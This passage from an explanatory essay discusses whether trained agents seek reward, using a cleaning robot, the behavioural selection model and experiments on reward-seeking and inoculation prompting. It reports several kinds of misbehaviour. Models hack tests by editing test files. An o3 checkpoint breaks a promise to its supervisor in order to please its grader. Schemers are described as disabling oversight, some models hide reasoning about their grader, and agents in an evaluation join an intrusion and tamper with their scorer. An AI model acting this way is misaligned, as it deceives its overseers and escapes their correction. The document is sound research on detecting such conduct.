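He also rejects an appeal to theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually find the best policy for any reward. If those theorems applied to people, he argues, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems require the learner to explore thoroughly, but an agent in the real world cannot try everything and survive. An agent that already cares about putting away rubbish might also avoid pressing its reward button because it foresees that doing so would change what it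 cares about. This last argument applies only to agents that can predict the effects of their own training.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that policy-gradient methods strengthen the computations that came before a reward. He corrected this in November 2022, and now accepts that it is not true in general. His revised claim is that these methods make certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. This fits the worked update, which raised the probability of an action without identifying any computation behind it.

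### Planners, visible scores and models that know about training

Some agents represent reward and use it to choose their actions. R-Max plans with tables, and if those tables showed that pressing a button led to 100 points and cleaning the rug led to 6, it would press the button. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximiser of reward, works this way, and allows that the choice of algorithm may affect what an agent wants.

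Actor-critic methods fall between these cases. During training, the predictions of a value function, called the critic, help determine which actions the policy learns to repeat. After training, engineers can remove the critic and let the policy choose actions alone, or keep it to compare possible actions, in which case its predictions directly guide what the agent does.

An agent may also receive information about reward while it works. Suppose a language model writes a program, sees that it passed seven of ten tests, and revises it. The model's parameters do not change between the two attempts, so the test result can improve the second attempt only if the model uses it. Training that rewards successful revisions will encourage the model to use the score. The model may treat the score as evidence about whether the program works or simply try to raise the score, and both would earn the same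 reward in most cases.

Language models also start reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge about it, because their training text covers rewards, graders and AI training. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models reasoning about whether they are in training and what a likely grading system would score highly. This undermines the assumption that a model has few thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would have to begin before an agent knew what reward was. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems pursue reward.

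He does not think that language models' frequent reward hacking refutes his original claim. In his later answer, he distinguishes unintended solutions to a task from attempts to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution, while one that rewrites the grader to award full marks is a better candidate for a reward optimiser. He also points out that a model which writes that it wants a high reward may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or may want the reward only as a means to something else.

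An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is harder to classify. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Brennan and colleagues, an independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. That is closer to seeking a high grade for its own sake than writing test answers into code is. But Brennan and colleagues warn that these observations do not establish how the agents acquired the behaviour, and the investigation also recorded refusals and restraint. Turner's standard would still require showing that ordinary training had produced agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task.

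### Several motives, one reward

In 2025 Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives survive training. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, which is anything inside a model that helps to drive its behaviour. The model asks which patterns lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to influence the AI after release. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this measure:

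- Fitness-seekers want influence after release for its own sake, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge could behave identically in training. If a grader gives full marks for code that contains the expected test answers, the fitness-seeker writes such code to get the marks. The schemer does so because a high score helps it survive until release, and the kludge does so because it tends to make tests pass. Their behaviour may diverge when a new opportunity appears. The post predicts that a schemer might disable oversight to gain power and that a capable reward-seeker might find inventive ways to secure its reward. A kludge is unlikely to pursue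 an unfamiliar strategy competently.

It is possible to show with numbers why reward alone does not choose between such motives. Suppose the robot's policy is a mixture of three fixed policies. One always heads for the rug and starts with a share of 20%, one looks for dust and has 10%, and one wanders about and has 70%. In the training rooms all the dust is on the rug, so the first two both earn 1 and wandering earns 0. Train the mixture until wandering has fallen to 10%:

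| Policy | Share at the start | Share after natural gradient | Share after ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the rug | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Look for dust | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Wander | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The natural gradient keeps the original ratio of two to one between the equally rewarded policies. The ordinary gradient increases it to about five to one. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this holds in general for such mixtures. Under the ordinary gradient, policies that earn less than the best shrink towards zero, and any initial difference between equally good policies grows.

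They tested the idea by building language models that contained known alternatives. They made 1,500 examples from 375 multiple-choice questions and labelled each example as set A or set B. A character called Alice answered the questions in set A and refused those in set B, while Bob did the opposite. After supervised training on these examples, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, answered as each character about half the time.

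The researchers then used reinforcement learning on set A alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on set A, close to the original model's 65.1%, but fell from 40% to zero on set B. The underlying questions were the same in both sets, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on set B produced the opposite result. Similar patterns appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and in a version of the experiment where the two policies reasoned in different languages.

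Another of their experiments comes closer to a choice between equally rewarded policies. The model learned three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The training examples contained the 2025 policy three times as often as the 2026 policy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, both of these policies could earn full reward, but the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After later training on questions labelled 2026, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answered them.

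These models behave this way because the researchers built the alternatives into them. Barzdukas and colleagues call their work a clean special case of the behavioural selection model. They offer it as proof that such failures can happen, but do not claim that natural failures work the same way. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how many motives exist at the start or how strong each one is, and training can change a motive as well as make it more or less common.

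The behavioural selection model also leaves out other influences. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes reflection as the most important of these, since an AI might change its motives by thinking about them, and says reflection could even be the main cause of what AI systems want. The paper also expects motives to change after release if AI systems gain better memory and ways of communicating, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone does not explain.

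### The same reward under a different instruction

If several motives can earn the same reward, it might be possible to change which one a model learns without changing the reward. Experiments on reward hacking have tried this, prompted by a 2025 finding that Brennan and colleagues summarise. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained to exploit coding tests went on to behave badly in unrelated safety tasks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more widely.

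*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models' scores on tests of misalignment rose clearly as they learned to hack their reward, but did not rise in models that never learned to hack. The researchers then gave some models an inoculation prompt, an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable. These models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were lower than those of other reward hackers and very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

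The grader rewarded the same behaviour with or without the instruction, yet the resulting models behaved differently in other tasks. One interpretation is that rewarding a model for hacking against its users' wishes strengthens a general tendency to disregard those wishes, while rewarding it for hacking with permission strengthens a tendency to do as it is told. The result supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent was doing when it earned the reward, but it does not show that either model wanted reward.

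Teaching the model in advance that hacking was acceptable did not work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief far more often than the original model did, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, and it judged its own hacks more favourably. But the belief did not prevent emergent misalignment. An instruction present during each training task had an effect that the stated belief did not, so a model's stated opinion of its behaviour may be a poor guide to what training will reinforce.

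Inoculation also works without a reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They kept flawed examples in the training data and changed the prompts to ask for the flaw. For instance, if the examples contained code that worked only on the given tests, the new prompt asked for such code. Across four settings, this made the models learn less of the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the desired abilities.

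They also found that a prompt worked better if it already produced the unwanted behaviour strongly before training. The update formula may explain why. With a step size of 1, training on one hacked example raises the hack's score by 0.95 if an ordinary prompt leads to the hack 5% of the time, but by only 0.10 if an inoculation prompt leads to it 90% of the time. The inoculation prompt already makes the hack likely, so training has less to change. This calculation ignores how a network shares its parameters, but it agrees with the result.

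Inoculation can selectively block the habit that the instruction names. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, with an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model performs its new habits only when it sees a prompt like the one used in training. If that were the full explanation, inoculation should suppress good habits along with bad ones, and the capitals should have disappeared too.

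Even so, a model may keep an inoculated habit. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common methods of preventing emergent misalignment can leave it to appear only in particular contexts, and inoculated models can still behave badly under some system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An evaluation that uses only ordinary prompts would miss this, so engineers who use inoculation also need to test models under prompts that resemble the training instruction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a more selective use of the method that narrows the range of prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and preserves more of the wanted behaviour.

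## What a trained agent's internal states track

Training with the same reward can produce different internal states in an agent, and the agent's behaviour in training may not show which it has. The cleaning robot, for example, stays on the rug while it works. Suppose its engineers find a unit in the network whose value is high whenever the robot is cleaning the rug and low at other times. When they force the value down, the robot drives away. The unit tracks something, since its value varies with some property of the robot's situation and guides the robot's behaviour accordingly. It is less clear which property the unit tracks, or whether it could ever misrepresent that property.

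A correlation by itself can't be wrong, so to call an internal state mistaken, we need a standard for what it should indicate. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip what they see. The person reaches left for things on the right, so their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, even though its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

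In teleosemantics, this standard comes from purpose. Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content, or what it is about, depends on what the state is for. If the unit's function is to indicate dust, a high value on a spotless floor is an error, much as a heart fails when it stops pumping.

### Dust, counts or the rug

In training, three things almost always happened together: new dust came off the floor, the sensor in the intake registered it, and the robot was on the rug. The unit could be tracking any of them. The engineers can find out more by separating them:

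| Situation | Unit tracks new dust removed | Unit tracks sensor counts | Unit tracks the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor jams while the robot cleans the dusty rug | High, so the robot stays | Low, so it leaves | High, so it stays |
| The robot tips dust out of its bin in the hallway and collects it again | Low, so it leaves | High, so it carries on | Low, so it leaves |
| Someone cleans the rug, moves it to the bedroom and puts the robot on it | Low, so it leaves | Low, so it leaves | High, so it stays |

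Moving the rug and running either of the other two tests would distinguish these three possibilities, but there may be others. A unit that tracked the place where the rug used to lie would give the same three results as one that tracked dust. To rule this out, the engineers would also have to clean that spot and send the robot there.

Suppose they run every test they can think of and find that the unit tracks the rug. When the robot stays on a clean rug, the unit may be correctly representing the rug or wrongly representing dust, and both descriptions fit every reading. The principle that the unit represents whatever training selected it to indicate doesn't settle the question, because training selected a unit that went up with all three. This is the indeterminacy problem for teleosemantics.

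### Causes, users and tasks

Karen Neander would decide what the state represents by looking at what causes it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain her view with the example of a toad. Some states in the toad's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving comes into view, and natural selection favoured them because toads that had them caught more flies. On Neander's view, these states represent small, dark, moving things. Likewise, if the robot's unit gets its input from the camera and responds to the rug's pattern, it represents the rug. The unit is then correct even when the rug is clean, and the fault lies in its connection to the wheels, which keeps the robot on the rug when there is nothing to clean.

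Millikan looks instead at what uses the state and what had to be true for that use to succeed. A toad that snaps at a small dark thing benefits only if the thing is food, so on her view the state that triggers the snap represents food. In the robot, part of the network uses the unit's activity to keep the robot in place. Staying in place led to reward in training because there was dust to collect, so the unit represents dust and is wrong when it activates on a clean rug.

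Nicholas Shea holds that what a system's internal states represent depends on the task the system performs. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains how Shea identifies that task. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or reinforce the behaviour that produces it. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at little black flying things because these were usually nutritious, so a frog that swallows something without nutritional value has failed. On this view, the robot's task cannot be visiting the rug, because visiting a clean rug would have brought it no reward. Its task could still be either removing dust or raising the count, since dust caused the counts and the counts caused the updates.

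Each proposal makes different evidence relevant. An engineer who accepts Neander's view would trace the unit's inputs, one who accepts Millikan's would study what later parts of the network do with the unit's output, and one who accepts Shea's would investigate what drove the training updates. The repairs might differ too, since on Neander's view the engineer should change how the network responds to the rug, whereas on Millikan's the unit itself needs correcting. Either repair could produce a robot that leaves clean rugs alone, so the dispute is partly about where in the network the fault lies.

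### Whether training gives a language model's states content

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that if only evolution could give states content, language models' states would have none. Goldstein and Levinstein avoid this conclusion by treating training as a kind of selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error tend to last. They don't think it matters that training, unlike genetic mutation, moves in the direction of improvement, because natural selection and training both create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

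Even if training gives a language model's states some content, they could be about words rather than the things words refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the lists of numbers inside such a model could refer to anything in the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, including links to sensory states and to other words, and conclude that only referential grounding, a direct connection to things in the world, would answer the question. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière think RLHF can deepen this connection, though some models achieve it in limited domains without RLHF. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

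Williams gives an example of why the type of training might matter. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, doesn't penalise a likely continuation for being false. In RLHF, raters can mark an answer down for that reason. Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text, while one with RLHF can acquire tasks such as giving true answers.

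Applied to the robot, the two halves of this argument support different conclusions. Training would not have registered dust that left the floor without passing the sensor, which suggests that the task was to raise the count, just as the task in pretraining is to predict text. But removing dust caused the counts, much as giving a false answer causes a rater to mark it down and so affects the reward, which suggests that the task was to remove dust. Anyone who uses training history to determine content therefore needs a rule for how far back along the causal chain to look. The chain can also be unreliable, as it is when a reward model favours neat formatting.

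Knowing a model's task doesn't settle what its internal states are about, because a model might represent the world as a step towards predicting text. Some researchers look for such representations by checking whether relations among internal states mirror relations among things, which is called structural correspondence. For example, Williams describes a study in which words for similar colours produced similar activity in models trained only on text. But such matches are easy to find, since distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance. The match with colours might also be a side effect, if the models rely on patterns in how people use colour words and those patterns happen to resemble the relations among colours.

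Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must depend on the internal relations, and its success must depend on how closely those relations match the thing represented. To test this, researchers could adjust the model's activity to better fit either real geography or the statistics of place names, and see which adjustment improves performance more. Geography and the statistics can differ, for example in Australia, where people may mention Sydney more often than Canberra, the capital.

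Williams discusses a partial test, a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. They found directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity for a city away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that they did not compare geography with word statistics. He also thinks they were wrong to score the answers for truth, because the models had only been pretrained and so their task was to produce likely text.

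*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) argues against teleosemantics that a history of selection can't explain how a system first came to represent anything. Selection can give a state content only if the system already uses the state to guide what it does, and Wu argues that this organised use is already part of representing something. For a system to represent in the full sense that interests Wu, its operations must be sensitive to what its states are about, and its mistakes must count as mistakes within its own organisation, not just to an outside observer. Wu grants that natural selection presupposes no representation, and that teleosemantics was meant to explain which content a state has, not how representation began.

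The objection challenges the assumption that the unit represents dust, counts or the rug at all. Engineers who find that a unit steers the wheels have found a cause of the robot's behaviour, but they need a further argument to call that cause a representation. A robot that is still learning at least compares the reward it expected with the reward it received. A frozen robot on a clean rug may have no process that could register a mistake, so it is a harder case by Wu's standard.

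### Reward as evidence of value

States that represent value could likewise be about the reward signal itself or about something the signal indicates. De Font-Reaulx argues for the second by comparing reward with perception. The pattern of light on the retina updates our representation of how far away an object is, but that representation is about distance, not the retina. On his view, reward signals similarly update representations of what he calls basic value, the quantity that the mind tries to obtain.

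He rejects two other accounts of what reward corresponds to in people. Nativists identify it with innate signals, such as those from food, sex and injury. Science and love would then be worth pursuing only as a means to these signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Supporters of the goal-based view identify reward with achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or helping one's children flourish. But if people learn these goals, something must already have guided the learning.

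In his mathematical version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. The agent never observes basic value directly, but receives a signal $o$ that gives evidence about it. One way to learn is to start with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Temporal-difference learning also works if $o$ takes the place of the reward, provided that the signal is right on average:

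$$\mathbb{E}[\,o_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true value of the parameter. Under this condition, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state converges to the correct long-term values, given the usual assumptions about how it learns.

Suppose cleaning the middle of the rug is worth 6, but the sensor reads 5 half the time and 7 the other half. The errors average out, so the condition holds. Now suppose the robot tips out 6 units of dust and collects them again, which is worth nothing. The sensor reads 6 every time, so the condition fails, and more experience only reinforces the wrong estimate. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

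An agent that treats reward as evidence has a reason not to tamper with its reward signal, since tampering would produce misleading evidence about what it is trying to obtain. It can also revise its estimates by reasoning. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less.

It is hard to say what makes an agent's value representations about healthy eating rather than sugar. The temporal-difference rule makes the same updates whichever they are about, and its estimates approach the long-term average of the signal. Those estimates are mistaken only if they should match something else. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by how it regulates motivation, and says that nothing in the world needs to correspond to it. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and says we could explain Kurt's psychology even if holiness did not exist. This example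 shows how someone could aim at something other than a signal, but not which agents do.

An agent's response to new information could help to show whether it treats its reward signal as evidence. If it learns that the signal is faulty and then lowers its estimate of what the signal recommended, it is treating the signal as evidence. A robot with only a dust count and a table of values cannot make that correction. This test therefore suits agents that have beliefs about where their rewards come from better than it suits simple learners. Language models may be agents of this kind, and researchers can alter the models' beliefs about reward in experiments.

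### From a coin to a grader

Early experiments changed the agent's environment rather than its beliefs. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, even if that meant missing the coin. The agent had kept its skill at getting through the level but used it to reach the wrong place. This result became a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

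The experiment showed that the coin's position was not guiding the agent. By itself, it did not show whether the agent was tracking the direction, the final wall or something else, or what the agent's internal states represented. On Neander's view, a state that responded to the wall could have represented it correctly, while on Shea's view the agent failed at its task when it missed the coin.

For a language model, the relevant object may be its grader, which researchers cannot move across a screen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed models' beliefs about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, meaning how far a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader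 rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend.

The researchers separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and company leaders preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the two copies should write different code. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

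Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models might have disbelieved such odd claims or recognised that they were being tested. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The experiment also needed two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about only one authority at a time. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leaders would support the law and adopted the style, which made it look as though the model cared about European law. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users could copy the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. Documents that describe users as wanting the opposite rule out this explanation.

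Take a behaviour that one authority prefers and the other does not. Let $p$ be how often the model does it when it believes that the grader prefers it, and $q$ how often the model does it when it believes that the other authority does. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each term is the logit of a rate. A positive difference means that the model favours the grader. The logit scale is useful because percentage points can understate a large change in a behaviour that is already very common or rare. For example, a rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points.

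To check the method, the researchers trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right authority, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, because the training did move the copy towards users, but the method still partly failed on one model whose target they knew.

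### Breaking a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. They tested these on 14 sets of coding tasks.

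On average, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over every other authority. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain in the other two. How checkpoints resolved conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simple explanation that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better, because better absorption should have affected those conflicts too.

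Coding style is morally neutral, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and could then keep the promise or break it to complete the work. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks, while the leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in percentage points | Difference in logits |
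|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and it then made the promise and broke it. In a second task, where it was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

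The 87% figure is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion did not make the model much less honest. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after seeing either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The best evidence of reward-seeking is therefore the difference between the two versions of the late checkpoint.

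The researchers also tested whether learning to hack rewards makes a model more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of two models that it had trained on coding tasks graded by tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The table gives the shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists in short Python exercises:

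| Model | Average shift against all three other authorities | Shift against users alone |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 15 points | 7 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught something broader than that trick. Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 agrees with these results. The table covers only one style choice in one set of tasks, but the hacking versions also favoured the grader more in most other tests. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task.

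The increase across o3's training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming problems. The checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used because they had no safety training. Fine-tuning could have changed more than the models' beliefs. In some tasks, models often failed to recall the documents, so a small shift might mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't recall the relevant belief. The documents may also have made one authority more convincing than another, which could distort any single measurement but wouldn't explain why later checkpoints changed.

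The method shows that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not why it does so. A fitness-seeker and a schemer, in the terms of the behavioural selection model, could get the same score.

The late checkpoint's broken promises also fit more than one view of what its dispositions are for. If training selected a disposition to satisfy the grader because this earned reward, the disposition was doing what it was selected to do when the model broke its promise. If the disposition's purpose came from the developers' intention to produce a model that respects their wishes, the disposition was malfunctioning.

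Behaviour outside controlled experiments is harder to interpret. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the Hugging Face agents took an interest in their scorer. That interest is consistent with reward-seeking, but without a comparison like the one between the two fine-tuned copies, it doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had believed something different about the scorer.

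### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can also study activations, the values that units in a network take as it processes an input. They often use a probe, a small separate network trained to predict some fact from the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

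A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. The researchers therefore edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that such experiments can test: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The retina's output, for instance, contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before that information is easy to use. A simple probe can show that information is present in a usable format, but showing that the system uses it requires an intervention, such as editing the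 activations.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a language model about supposed biases in reward models, and trained it to favour those biases. Højmark and colleagues report that models taught such beliefs went on to behave accordingly. Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who weren't told about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. Because the researchers had planted the objective themselves, the exercise showed that such tools can help to find an objective like this, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

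Newer evidence comes from models in which nobody planted an objective. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs in the activations that the model was aware of a grader, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes found that the model represented environments that were easier to hack differently from those that were harder to hack. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers weakened the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

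Both findings suggest that a model's written reasoning can leave out thoughts about its grader. Only the Claude Fable 5 experiment shows that a model's internal representation of its grader affected behaviour, because the Claude Opus 4.8 monitor detected signs of awareness without changing them. A monitor could also respond to something that merely accompanies grading, such as a test's format, so researchers have to check what it detects, just as the robot's engineers had to distinguish dust from the rug.

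A representation of the grader is different from a representation of reward. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that, in common forms of training, a network processes an input first and the reward changes its weights afterwards. The reward therefore doesn't affect how the network processes that input, so any state that guided the action could have predicted the reward but not responded to its arrival.

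In other cases, information about reward does affect what a system does next. Butlin describes algorithm distillation, in which a model can link past rewards to its earlier observations and actions, which affects its later actions. AlphaGo's value network evaluates possible future positions and influences the program's moves, even after training has ended and no rewards arrive. An internal state that researchers describe as representing reward could therefore be a record of past reward, a forecast of success or a belief about a grader.

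Some evaluative states may not come from reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions work by Oscar Gilg on states in language models that seem to represent things as good or bad, and that affect which tasks a model chooses and how it detects errors. Butlin thinks these states result more from modelling a character than from reinforcement learning. If so, finding a state that evaluates outcomes and guides action would not show that a reward function produced it.

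On the causal-role theory, researchers can establish what a state is for by intervening on it and finding out what it contributes now. On selected-effects theories, they also need evidence that training kept the state because of that contribution. The result from Claude Fable 5 comes closest to providing this evidence, because the representation of the grader helped the model earn reward during training, and training strengthens what helps earn reward. But the representation could have developed in pretraining because it helped predict text about graders. Researchers could investigate this by weakening the representation in some copies of the model early in reinforcement learning and then continuing to train them. If training repeatedly restored the representation when it increased reward, but not when it made no difference to reward, this would be good evidence that earning reward was part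 of its purpose.
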